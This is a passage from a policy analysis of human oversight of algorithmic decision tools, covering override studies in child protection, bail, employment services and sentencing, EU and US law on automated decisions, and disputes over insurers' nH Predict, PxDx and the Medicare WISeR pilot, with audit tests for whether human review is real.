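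The override rate is a poor measure of any of this. The reviewer overrode 150 recommendations, or 15 per cent. A colleague who corrected 90 wrong ones and reversed 60 right ones would have the same override rate but leave only 70 errors.

### Three patterns in the records

Researchers have named several ways people misuse scores. Automation bias is the habit of accepting an output without checking it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two forms of it. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, someone acts on a false alarm despite information that contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite habit of ignoring an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still predicts better than the person does. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype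 about the person concerned.

| Pattern | What an agency would find in its decision log |
| --- | --- |
| Automation bias | Staff rarely reverse any recommendation, including the wrong ones (*c* and *r* are both close to zero) |
| Distrust of algorithms | Staff reverse right recommendations almost as often as wrong ones, and their decisions change little after the score arrives |
| Selective adherence | Among people with the same score, staff follow harsh recommendations more often for one group than for another |

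An ordinary log doesn't record which recommendations were wrong, so an override rate of 2 per cent could mean that staff accept recommendations uncritically or that the algorithm is very good. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a worker may trust a risk score and still decide against an investigation, for instance because the agency recently investigated the same family, so an override doesn't prove distrust.

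Most of the evidence for automation bias comes from diagnosis, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, where a person could in principle work out the right answer. Evidence of distrust comes mostly from forecasting, such as predicting which students will do well. Allocation scores are usually forecasts, so distrust may be the more common problem with them. However, time pressure and complicated tasks make people rely on a system too much, and caseworkers often face both.

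Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested for two of these patterns in three Dutch survey experiments. They gave participants a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and attributed it to either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no automation bias in any of the three. But they measured automation bias as following the algorithm more than the expert, so they would not have detected participants who deferred too much to both.

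In the second experiment, 904 members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made officials more alert to discrimination. Their explanation is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, and people may find it easier to avoid stereotypes in a survey than when handling real cases at the end of a long day.

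### The same applicant with a different score

To measure how much a score sways people, researchers need it to vary for reasons unrelated to the person being scored. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, using 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well, training one on a single earlier year of applicants and the other on two years. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73 per cent of applicants. The admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

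For applicants with two different scores, let *Y*(*H*) be 1 if the university would admit the applicant after officers saw the higher score, and *Y*(*L*) be 1 if it would do so after they saw the lower one. Each is 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues call the average difference algorithmic sensitivity:

*AS* = E[*Y*(*H*) − *Y*(*L*)].

The estimated effect was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be zero. It also didn't grow steadily with the gap between the scores. When officers saw an applicant's higher score, the university was more likely to admit the applicant if the gap was four points, but less likely if it was five.

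Lee and colleagues conclude that the experiment rules out substantial sensitivity. That is right in percentage points, since the margin of error excludes effects much larger than one point. But the university admitted only about 4 per cent of these applicants, so a one-point effect would raise someone's chance of admission by a quarter, which a rejected applicant might consider substantial.

The officers also had good reasons to look beyond the score. They read recommendation letters, which the models didn't have, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, with no cutoff. The officers may have ignored the score, or used it but discounted small differences. The experiment can't show which they did. It also can't show whether their decisions were good, because admissions have no agreed right answer.

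### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault created a similar test in child protection. From August 2016, workers on Allegheny County's hotline saw a score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call. The score reflected the predicted chance that the agency would later place a child in care, or that someone would report the child again. If the score for placement alone was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and a worker who didn't want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval.

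The county later discovered that its database had sometimes returned zeros in place of a family's real history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

Workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among calls whose recalculated score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

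The workers also noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose recalculated score was higher than the displayed one, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated roughly the same share of calls that deserved the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. They therefore avoided many of the omission errors that automation bias would have caused.

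Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls that displayed the mandatory label, and 57 per cent of those that displayed it by mistake. Below the highest scores, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what happened after a visit, because a worker can agree with a recalculated score and still be wrong about a child. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted more than half of the families for services when the score should have been higher, and 15 per cent of the others. This supports the workers' choices, although acceptance is another official's decision and nobody can observe it for calls that workers screened out.

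The workers had several advantages. They heard the call themselves, could open the county's records, which still held the correct history, and had learned the job before the score existed. It isn't clear that people who had always worked with a score would do as well. The tool didn't list the facts behind the score. With such a list, workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have decided that they didn't need to open the records.

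The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because the true facts were available elsewhere. A worker would find it much harder to notice that a model gave the wrong weight to a correct fact.

Lee and colleagues report that, in a 2024 study by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. A count of corrections would not show this. If ten recommendations are each wrong by one point and two are each wrong by ten, a monitor who corrects only the small errors fixes ten of the twelve but removes only a third of the total error. An agency should therefore check the size of the missed errors as well as their number.

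### Bail judges and the minority who beat the algorithm

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Only 10 per cent of the judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases overall. It recommended jail in about 16 per cent of cases, and judges overrode 54 per cent of those recommendations, compared with 12 per cent of the recommendations to release.

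A judge might override a recommendation simply because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. To separate that preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 20 of the 80 miss court or face a new arrest. If only 16 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, the algorithm ranks defendants better than she does. The measure is

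*Δ* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the same release rate),

where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or face a new arrest. In this example *Δ* is 25 − 20 = 5 percentage points.

The judge had jailed some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would release, so nobody observed how they would have behaved if freed. To fill this gap, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Among defendants below a given score, they compared misconduct across judges who released smaller and larger shares, then extended the trend to estimate misconduct if a judge released everyone in that group.

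Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, so it is less likely that the main measure hid some part of the task that judges did well.

The 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm resembled the others in demographics, political affiliation and experience, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Their better results seem to come from the other factors they considered. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

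The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a released defendant faced a new charge for a serious violent offence, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. Misconduct among the people they released did not detectably change.

Letting only the best judges override the algorithm would be difficult, because Angelova and colleagues' estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even though the study left out judges with fewer than 100 cases. The researchers can still estimate roughly how many good judges there are.

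These judges also had little chance to learn anything new, because they generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant a question. A caseworker who interviews an applicant for an hour has more to add, as did the teams in the Colorado trial when they heard the new allegation. The bail results are therefore a strong warning about overrides made from a file, but less so about overrides made after a proper conversation.

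### Swedish jobseekers and the choice between need and benefit

A caseworker might override a needs-based score because she thinks someone else would benefit more, which would look like an error if judged only by need. Rambjer (2025) tested this explanation in *Prediction versus Discretion*, using 2022 records from Sweden's public employment service. An algorithm there predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommends coaching, training or other support for those with the worst prospects. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will get, so they are assigned to caseworkers almost at random.

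If places in these programmes go to the people who need them most, those left to search alone should be the ones who find work easily. So for a given number of places, a higher employment rate among people searching alone indicates better targeting. Caseworkers' departures from the algorithm lowered that rate by 1.3 percentage points, and only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm.

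Rambjer found that employment was lower overall among jobseekers whose caseworkers departed from the algorithm more often. On average, these caseworkers had chosen people who were less in need but did not benefit more from the programmes.

Poor prediction doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Caseworkers had to record a reason when they departed from certain recommendations, so Rambjer could identify cases where they left someone to search alone because they thought that person would soon find work. Their choices in those cases were better than random selection. She concludes that they were probably also pursuing other aims. A caseworker might, for example, spare a parent a course that clashes with school hours, and an employment rate wouldn't measure that benefit.

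The algorithm also recommended programmes for immigrants more often than their actual job prospects warranted. Caseworkers reduced the imbalance by giving more places to people born in Sweden. However, their overrides lowered employment among the Swedish-born and left it unchanged among immigrants. An auditor who checked only who got a place would have concluded that the caseworkers had made the allocation fairer.

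### Unequal departures from the same score

People with the same score can still receive different decisions. Judges in Kentucky already saw defendants' predicted risk, and in June 2011 they also began to receive a recommendation of leniency for lower-risk cases. Albright found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score.

Differences between judges explained most of the gap. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Suppose two judges each see 100 low-risk defendants, for whom the recommendation is leniency. One sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants and follows the recommendation 80 per cent of the time. The other sees 20 white and 80 Black defendants and follows it 40 per cent of the time. Each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, but 72 of the 100 white defendants get a lenient decision and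 only 48 of the 100 Black defendants do.

An agency needs to check for racial gaps both within each judge's caseload and across all cases. Checking only within caseloads would miss a gap caused by differences between courts, while checking only the total wouldn't show whether the gap came from those differences or from prejudice in individual judges. De-Arteaga and colleagues, citing a 2019 version of the Kentucky study, report that judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants, so both causes may have contributed.

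Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. According to Lee and colleagues, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. Judges also used the scores less over time, and the public safety gains the designers had expected did not appear. Albright cites the same study as evidence that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

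A court could defend leniency towards young offenders, even if youth predicts reoffending, because many people think the young are less to blame for their crimes. It could not defend leniency based on race, but the decision log would record both kinds of leniency simply as differences in override rates between groups. Someone would still have to judge which differences the law and the agency's aims allow.

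Overriding an algorithm's recommendations can also narrow racial gaps. Lee and colleagues describe a 2022 study of Allegheny County's hotline by Hao-Fei Cheng and co-authors. It found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that workers' decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. This doesn't establish that the workers were more accurate, but a rule against overrides would have widened the gap.

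### How to spend a limited number of overrides

A caseworker may be able to make only a few overrides, because places are scarce or a supervisor will object, but most research treats each override as a separate choice. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how she should use a limited number of overrides over several periods. In each period, a default rule gives a place to the person in greatest need, unless the caseworker uses an override to give it to someone who would benefit more.

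Suppose the hypothetical city has one flat to give out this week and one next week, and she can override only once across the two weeks. Each week there is a 50 per cent chance that an override would achieve nothing, because the neediest applicant would also benefit most. Otherwise, the gain is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10, measured, say, in extra months of stable housing.

If she saves the override, she will use it next week only if there is something to gain. That gives her a 50 per cent chance of an average gain of 5, so the saved override is worth 2.5. She should therefore use it this week only if the gain is at least 2.5, which has a 37.5 per cent chance of happening. With three weeks left, saving it would leave her two more chances and be worth about 3.9, so she should use it that week only if the gain is at least that much.

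The general rule compares the gain with what the override would be worth later. Let *V*(*t*, *k*) be the best total result she can expect with *t* periods and *k* overrides left. She should use one now if the gain is at least

*V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1).

Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, the size of the gains doesn't affect how often she should use an override. If every gain in the example were ten times as large, the threshold would rise to 25, and the chance of reaching it this week would still be 37.5 per cent.

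The shape of the distribution matters. Suppose that when there is a gain, it is 1 nine times out of ten and 41 the other time. The average is still 5 and the threshold is still 2.5, but she should now use the override this week only for a gain of 41, which has a 5 per cent chance of coming up. Waiting for a gain of at least 2.5, rather than taking the first gain of any size, raises the expected result by 18 per cent here, compared with only about 4 per cent in the first example. Caseworkers should therefore save their overrides if they occasionally see a case where one would prevent a disaster, but they lose little by using them early if they mostly see modest gains.

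Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with homelessness records from St Louis for 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there weren't using an algorithm, so the researchers fitted a short decision tree to their usual placements and counted each departure from it as an override. The odds that caseworkers would deny transitional housing to someone the tree would have placed there were 19 per cent lower when about four more households had left such housing in the previous week. The odds of an override of any kind were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than later in the working week.

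Both patterns fit the model, but they also have simpler explanations. People tend to be more generous when there is more to give, and Monday's cases may include difficult ones that built up over the weekend. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish these explanations from deliberate rationing. The data also don't show whether the overrides helped anyone.

A more serious limitation is that the caseworker in the model, unlike most of the bail judges, sees exactly how much each override would achieve and never makes a harmful one. If a caseworker's overrides do harm on average and she can't tell which ones help, it is best to allow her none.

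### Choices that might improve overrides

An agency could ask caseworkers to record a provisional decision before they see the score. This would preserve their own view of the case, and the agency could then count how often they changed their minds when the score was right and when it was wrong. None of the studies described here tested this approach. The bail judges received the score and recommendation in the same report as the facts of the case, which might have discouraged an independent view, but the data don't show that receiving them together caused the judges' mistakes. Recording a decision first also takes time, and people may defend an answer once they have written it down. An agency could test the approach by having staff decide first in a random half of cases.

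Recording reasons is better supported, though mainly as a way to learn from overrides. Rambjer needed the reasons Swedish caseworkers gave to separate overrides caused by poor predictions from those that served other aims. A useful form would at least distinguish "the record is wrong", "the record leaves something out" and "the score measures the wrong thing", because each needs a different fix. It isn't known whether writing a reason improves people's decisions. It might make them think, or lead them to accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid the paperwork.

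Requiring a supervisor's approval is a stronger version of the same idea. In Allegheny County, workers still screened out about a third of the calls with the mandatory label, and they were more willing to seek approval when the label was a mistake. The study can't show whether they would have caught more of these mistakes without the requirement, because every call with the label required approval.

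Feedback about individual cases may do harm. When the less accurate bail judges learned of one released defendant's violent arrest, they became harsher towards people who posed little risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, which is sensible only if they also know how often it is right. It should therefore be safer to give officials totals, such as telling a caseworker that 40 of her last 100 overrides turned out to be right. No study described here tested this kind of feedback on officials, though Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which outside facts are worth considering.

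Even totals take a long time to become informative. If 40 per cent of a caseworker's overrides are right, an agency would need the results of about 200 overrides to be fairly sure of detecting that she is below the 50 per cent needed to break even. At 15 overrides per 100 cases, she would have to handle more than 1,300 cases, and more if selective labels leave some results unknown. Most agencies would do better to pool results by type of case or by recorded reason for the override than to rank their staff.

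Finally, an agency could limit how many overrides each person makes. The reviewer at the start of this section made 150, of which 60 were right. If a cap of 50 blocked the other 100 at random, she would be right about 20 times and wrong about 30, leaving 110 errors, which is still worse than no overrides. If she instead kept the 50 she was surest of, and 35 of those were right, there would be 80 errors. A cap is therefore useful if people know which of their overrides are most likely to be right. The override-budget model assumes they do, without testing it.

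A cap on overrides can also pressure workers to follow every prediction, a complaint that staff in health insurance have made. The cap would be most harmful during a fault like the one in Allegheny County, when many scores are wrong at once and workers need to override them more often than usual. An agency that sets a cap should exempt factual corrections, so that a worker who finds a zero where a family's history should be can fix the record and rerun the score without it counting as an override.

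## Checking that human review is real

Whether overrides do more good than harm depends on who makes them and what that person knows, but many laws and policies require only that a person be involved. Ben Green examined 41 of them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, and none required an agency to test beforehand whether its staff could oversee the algorithm.

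### Green's case against oversight rules

Twenty of the 41 policies restrict only "solely" automated decisions, so a nominal human signature is enough to avoid the restriction. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information herself.

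Green cites evidence that officials who are free to overrule an algorithm often do so badly, as most of the bail judges did. He also cites evidence that explanations can lead people to trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check. Building on Bainbridge, he adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

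Green's second complaint is that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may never do so. Green thinks the court should have dealt directly with its doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness.

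Oversight rules can also shift blame from the people who chose a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the companies behind the system blamed its operators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but he had not chosen the system.

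In an experiment reported in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), 223 people judged a city's search for illegal holiday rentals from a description. They rated the decision-maker as more able and more benevolent when a person worked with the algorithm than when the process was fully automated, although they had no evidence that the person caught any errors. Two earlier studies found no such difference, but the 2025 result gives some support to the worry about legitimacy, because it suggests that an agency might gain trust by adding a reviewer who changes nothing.

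### Who has to prove that it works

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and to show evidence that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. He suggests testing this oversight in a laboratory, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who would use the algorithm, and monitoring it after launch.

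Green's proposal would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they became. For other uses, people should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the decision can rest mainly on the algorithm. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

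Some officials have shown these abilities. Allegheny County's hotline workers noticed many of the scores that were too low, and Colorado's child protection teams appear to have made better choices with a score than without one. Green himself cites the Allegheny study as an exception. These results suggest that oversight doesn't always fail, but they don't undermine the proposal, since an agency with evidence like Colorado's could use it to meet the burden of proof.

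A more serious difficulty is that the burden of proof falls only on the tool. Nobody requires caseworkers or judges to prove that they decide well without it, and some of them decide poorly. If a county waits three years for evidence, it keeps making its old mistakes during that time. An elected council could reduce this harm by approving a randomised trial first, and the tool itself only if the trial went well.

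Accuracy may be the wrong measure if the reviewer is there to hear the applicant or give reasons. The agency should then state that purpose and check that applicants reach someone who can change the result. Staff in a laboratory test may be unusually careful because they know they are being studied and have no queue waiting, so the agency needs to check the review again under ordinary working conditions.

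### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Under European guidance, the human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". Britain's data regulator likewise considers it insufficient for a person to have merely "rubber-stamped" a decision.

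In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A housing office that nearly always follows a score could face a similar argument, although the ruling concerned one company scoring people for another.

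The EU's AI Act sets more detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include those that help decide who gets public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

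These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

*WISeR Under Scrutiny*, a May 2026 alert from the law firm Crowell, compares laws that several US states have passed on insurers' refusals of medical care. Maryland and Nebraska prohibit insurers from denying, delaying or modifying care based solely on an algorithm, which leaves the same loophole as other rules against "solely" automated decisions. Arizona requires clinical staff to review each refusal individually, and medical directors "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". Indiana's narrower law requires a person to review the patient's medical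 record before an insurer automatically changes a billing code to a cheaper one.

The Arizona and Indiana rules are easier to enforce because they specify something a reviewer must do. An inspector can find out whether anyone opened the medical record, but would find it much harder to establish whether a decision that carries a doctor's name rested "solely" on an algorithm.

### nH Predict and the 1 per cent target

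In November 2023 two families sued UnitedHealth Group in federal court in Minnesota over care cut short by its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers, describes the case. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

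The families blame nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. UnitedHealth has said the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

The most important allegation for human review is that naviHealth staff risked discipline if they missed a target for the length of rehabilitation stays. Internal documents reportedly set the 2023 target at within 1 per cent of the predicted days. If the target applied to each patient, a case manager could extend a predicted 20-day stay by less than five hours. If it applied to the average across 50 such patients, she could add a total of ten days, and more only by cutting other stays short. Either way, she would have little freedom to act on what she learned about a patient, even if a doctor signed every refusal.

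No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let the breach of contract claims continue, ruling that federal law did not block them. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it intended the tool to replace doctors. By the summer of 2026, the case was moving towards a decision on whether the families could represent other patients.

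### What a 90 per cent reversal rate shows

The 90 per cent error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

Patients appealed 0.2 per cent of denials, and insurers reversed 90 per cent of those, so the appeals show that 0.18 per cent of all denials were wrong. Nobody knows how many of the other 99.8 per cent, which no patient challenged, were also wrong. Even the 0.18 per cent is a little uncertain, since an insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has sent documents that were missing the first time.

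In general, let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal and *v* the share of those appeals that succeed. If a successful appeal means that the denial was wrong and a failed one means that it was right, the error rate among all denials lies between

*a* *v* and *a* *v* + (1 − *a*).

With the alleged figures, the range is from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent, which is almost no information.

The error rate would be 90 per cent only if people were equally likely to appeal whether their denial was wrong or correct. For 100,000 denials, the alleged figures imply 180 successful appeals and 20 unsuccessful ones. If half of the denials were wrong, the people wrongly denied would have been nine times as likely to appeal as the others. If a tenth were wrong, they would have been 81 times as likely. The error rate could also exceed 90 per cent if the people with the strongest cases were too ill to appeal.

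The wider figures for Medicare Advantage are more informative because a larger share of denials is appealed. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, about 12 per cent of those denials were appealed, and more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. If 80 per cent succeeded, at least 9.6 per cent of all denials, or about 307,000, were wrong. The share could still be as high as 97.6 per cent if every denial that wasn't appealed was also wrong.

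A high reversal rate on appeal is a good reason to investigate, even though it isn't an error rate. Federal investigators found that insurers reversed 97 per cent of the appealed denials of nursing facility stays that naviHealth had processed. When appeals succeed that often, the insurer should also look at the denials that patients didn't appeal.

### Cigna's PxDx

The allegations against Cigna, another large American insurer, concern how little time its doctors spent on each refusal. Its PxDx system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the procedure. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the system sent mismatched claims to doctors, who refused them in batches. According to ProPublica, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

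Patients have sued Cigna, alleging that doctors denied claims at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's summary of the complaint. Cigna has said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool for common, low-cost procedures. It has also said that the tool doesn't deny anyone care because the check takes place after treatment, but a denial at that stage can still leave the patient with a bill.

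If the reported times are right, the doctors' signatures show that a doctor was present but not that anyone read the medical record, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. Some of the refusals may still have been correct, because a mismatch between a test and a diagnosis can be a good reason not to pay. The timing therefore doesn't establish how many claims Cigna should have paid.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

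In January 2026, traditional Medicare began WISeR, a pilot programme that screens treatments Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031 in six states, each with one private contractor. According to the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, doctors can either ask the contractor for approval before treating a patient or treat first and have the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays.

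Rising spending gives Medicare a reason to want more checks. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites research by KFF, a health policy organisation, on skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds. Medicare's average spending on each such service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. The AI review pilot excludes emergency care and services where a delay would put patients at substantial risk.

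WISeR's written rules for human review are strong. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss each resubmission with another clinician. CMS also audits the contractors.

The same document describes the fees that make critics doubt the review is independent. A contractor can earn a share of the savings when it refuses a request, but earns nothing when it approves one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, puts the maximum share at 20 per cent, while HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts it at 25 per cent. The newsletter also quotes a warning from CMS's own actuary that contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

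CMS has tried to counter this incentive. It pays only once per patient for a given treatment, pays nothing for a refusal that is later overturned, and cuts the fees of contractors that are slow or inaccurate. But low scores for quality reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to records that EFF obtained by suing CMS.

A simplified example shows how weak that penalty could be. Suppose a contractor earns $2,000 per refusal and makes 1,000 proper refusals, for $2 million. If it adds improper refusals and takes the full 10 per cent penalty, it earns $1,800 for every refusal, proper or improper. It would then earn more than $2 million with as few as 112 improper refusals, if none were overturned. CMS can also withhold payment or end the contract, so deterrence depends on whether its audits find the improper refusals.

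Appeals may not reveal wrongful refusals. *Record* (congress.wiki, 2026), a copy of the Senate record for 14 May, explains that when a contractor refuses a request in advance, Medicare denies the associated claim, and the ordinary right of appeal applies to that denial. A patient who gives up on the treatment has no denied claim to appeal, and the contractor keeps its fee unless the doctor successfully resubmits the request.

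### What the released records show

According to records that EFF published in September 2026, two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. CMS tells contractors to answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors reported that patients waited in pain.

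These figures show that there were delays and many refusals, but not that the refusals were wrong. The contractors were supposed to look for treatments that Medicare shouldn't pay for, so one would expect a low approval rate whether the pilot was working or failing. The most useful figures for judging the human review would be how long clinicians spent on each refusal and how often they approved a request that the software had flagged, but EFF's account doesn't give them.

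Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* contrasts this with an estimate that contractors approved only 62 per cent of Texas requests on the first try. Both could be true, because software could approve the simple requests while clinicians refused many of the rest. But if clinicians see only the requests that the software didn't approve, they know its result before they start their review.

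CMS has acted mainly on problems such as delays, technical failures and poor communication. It ordered Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its missed deadlines, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). Deadlines are easy to measure and patients need quick answers, but a contractor can meet a deadline by giving its clinicians less time for each file. Another contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready. That plan could have cost Medicare money, but no patient would have lost treatment because of it.

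The pilot was still running in November 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country. Epidural steroid injections for pain fell by 15.0 per cent from their earlier level, and the other targeted services by 19.5 per cent. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

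Congress could still end the pilot. In May 2026 its audit office found that lawmakers could overturn the pilot by resolution, and Democrats introduced resolutions in both chambers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot*. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports that a House committee voted in June to cut off the pilot's funding. CMS continues to release records, and EFF (2026) published more than 800 further pages in October.

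### Tests an auditor can run

An auditor can learn a good deal from documents that an agency or insurer should already have.

| Test | What to ask for | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per case | Time stamps, or reviewers' paid hours divided by the number of cases | Reviewers sign faster than anyone could read the file |
| Access to the file | A log of the records each reviewer opened before signing | The reviewer saw only the recommendation or a summary |
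| Power to depart without penalty | Staff targets, disciplinary records, and the steps for agreeing and disagreeing | Disagreeing takes extra forms or counts against the reviewer |
| Who gains from refusal | Contracts, bonus rules and budgets | The reviewer or her employer earns more when the answer is no |

When there are no reliable time stamps, an auditor can compare the hours reviewers were paid for with the hours their reviews should have taken. If the two WISeR contractors' clinicians spent ten minutes on each of 20,000 refusals, they needed about 3,300 hours over the three months, or roughly seven people working full time. Averages can mislead, though, because a reviewer might spend an hour on each of a few difficult cases and two seconds on each of the others.

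A reviewer can pass all four of these tests and still miss most errors, so the auditor should also plant some in the reviewer's normal queue. The auditor could take 50 past cases in which a panel of specialists agreed that the patient should have the treatment, and attach a recommendation to refuse it. If the reviewer approves treatment in 20 of them, she catches 40 per cent of such errors, with a plausible range of about 26 to 54 per cent. The queue should also include 50 cases in which the recommendation to refuse is correct. If she approves treatment in 20 of those too, she isn't telling good recommendations from bad ones.

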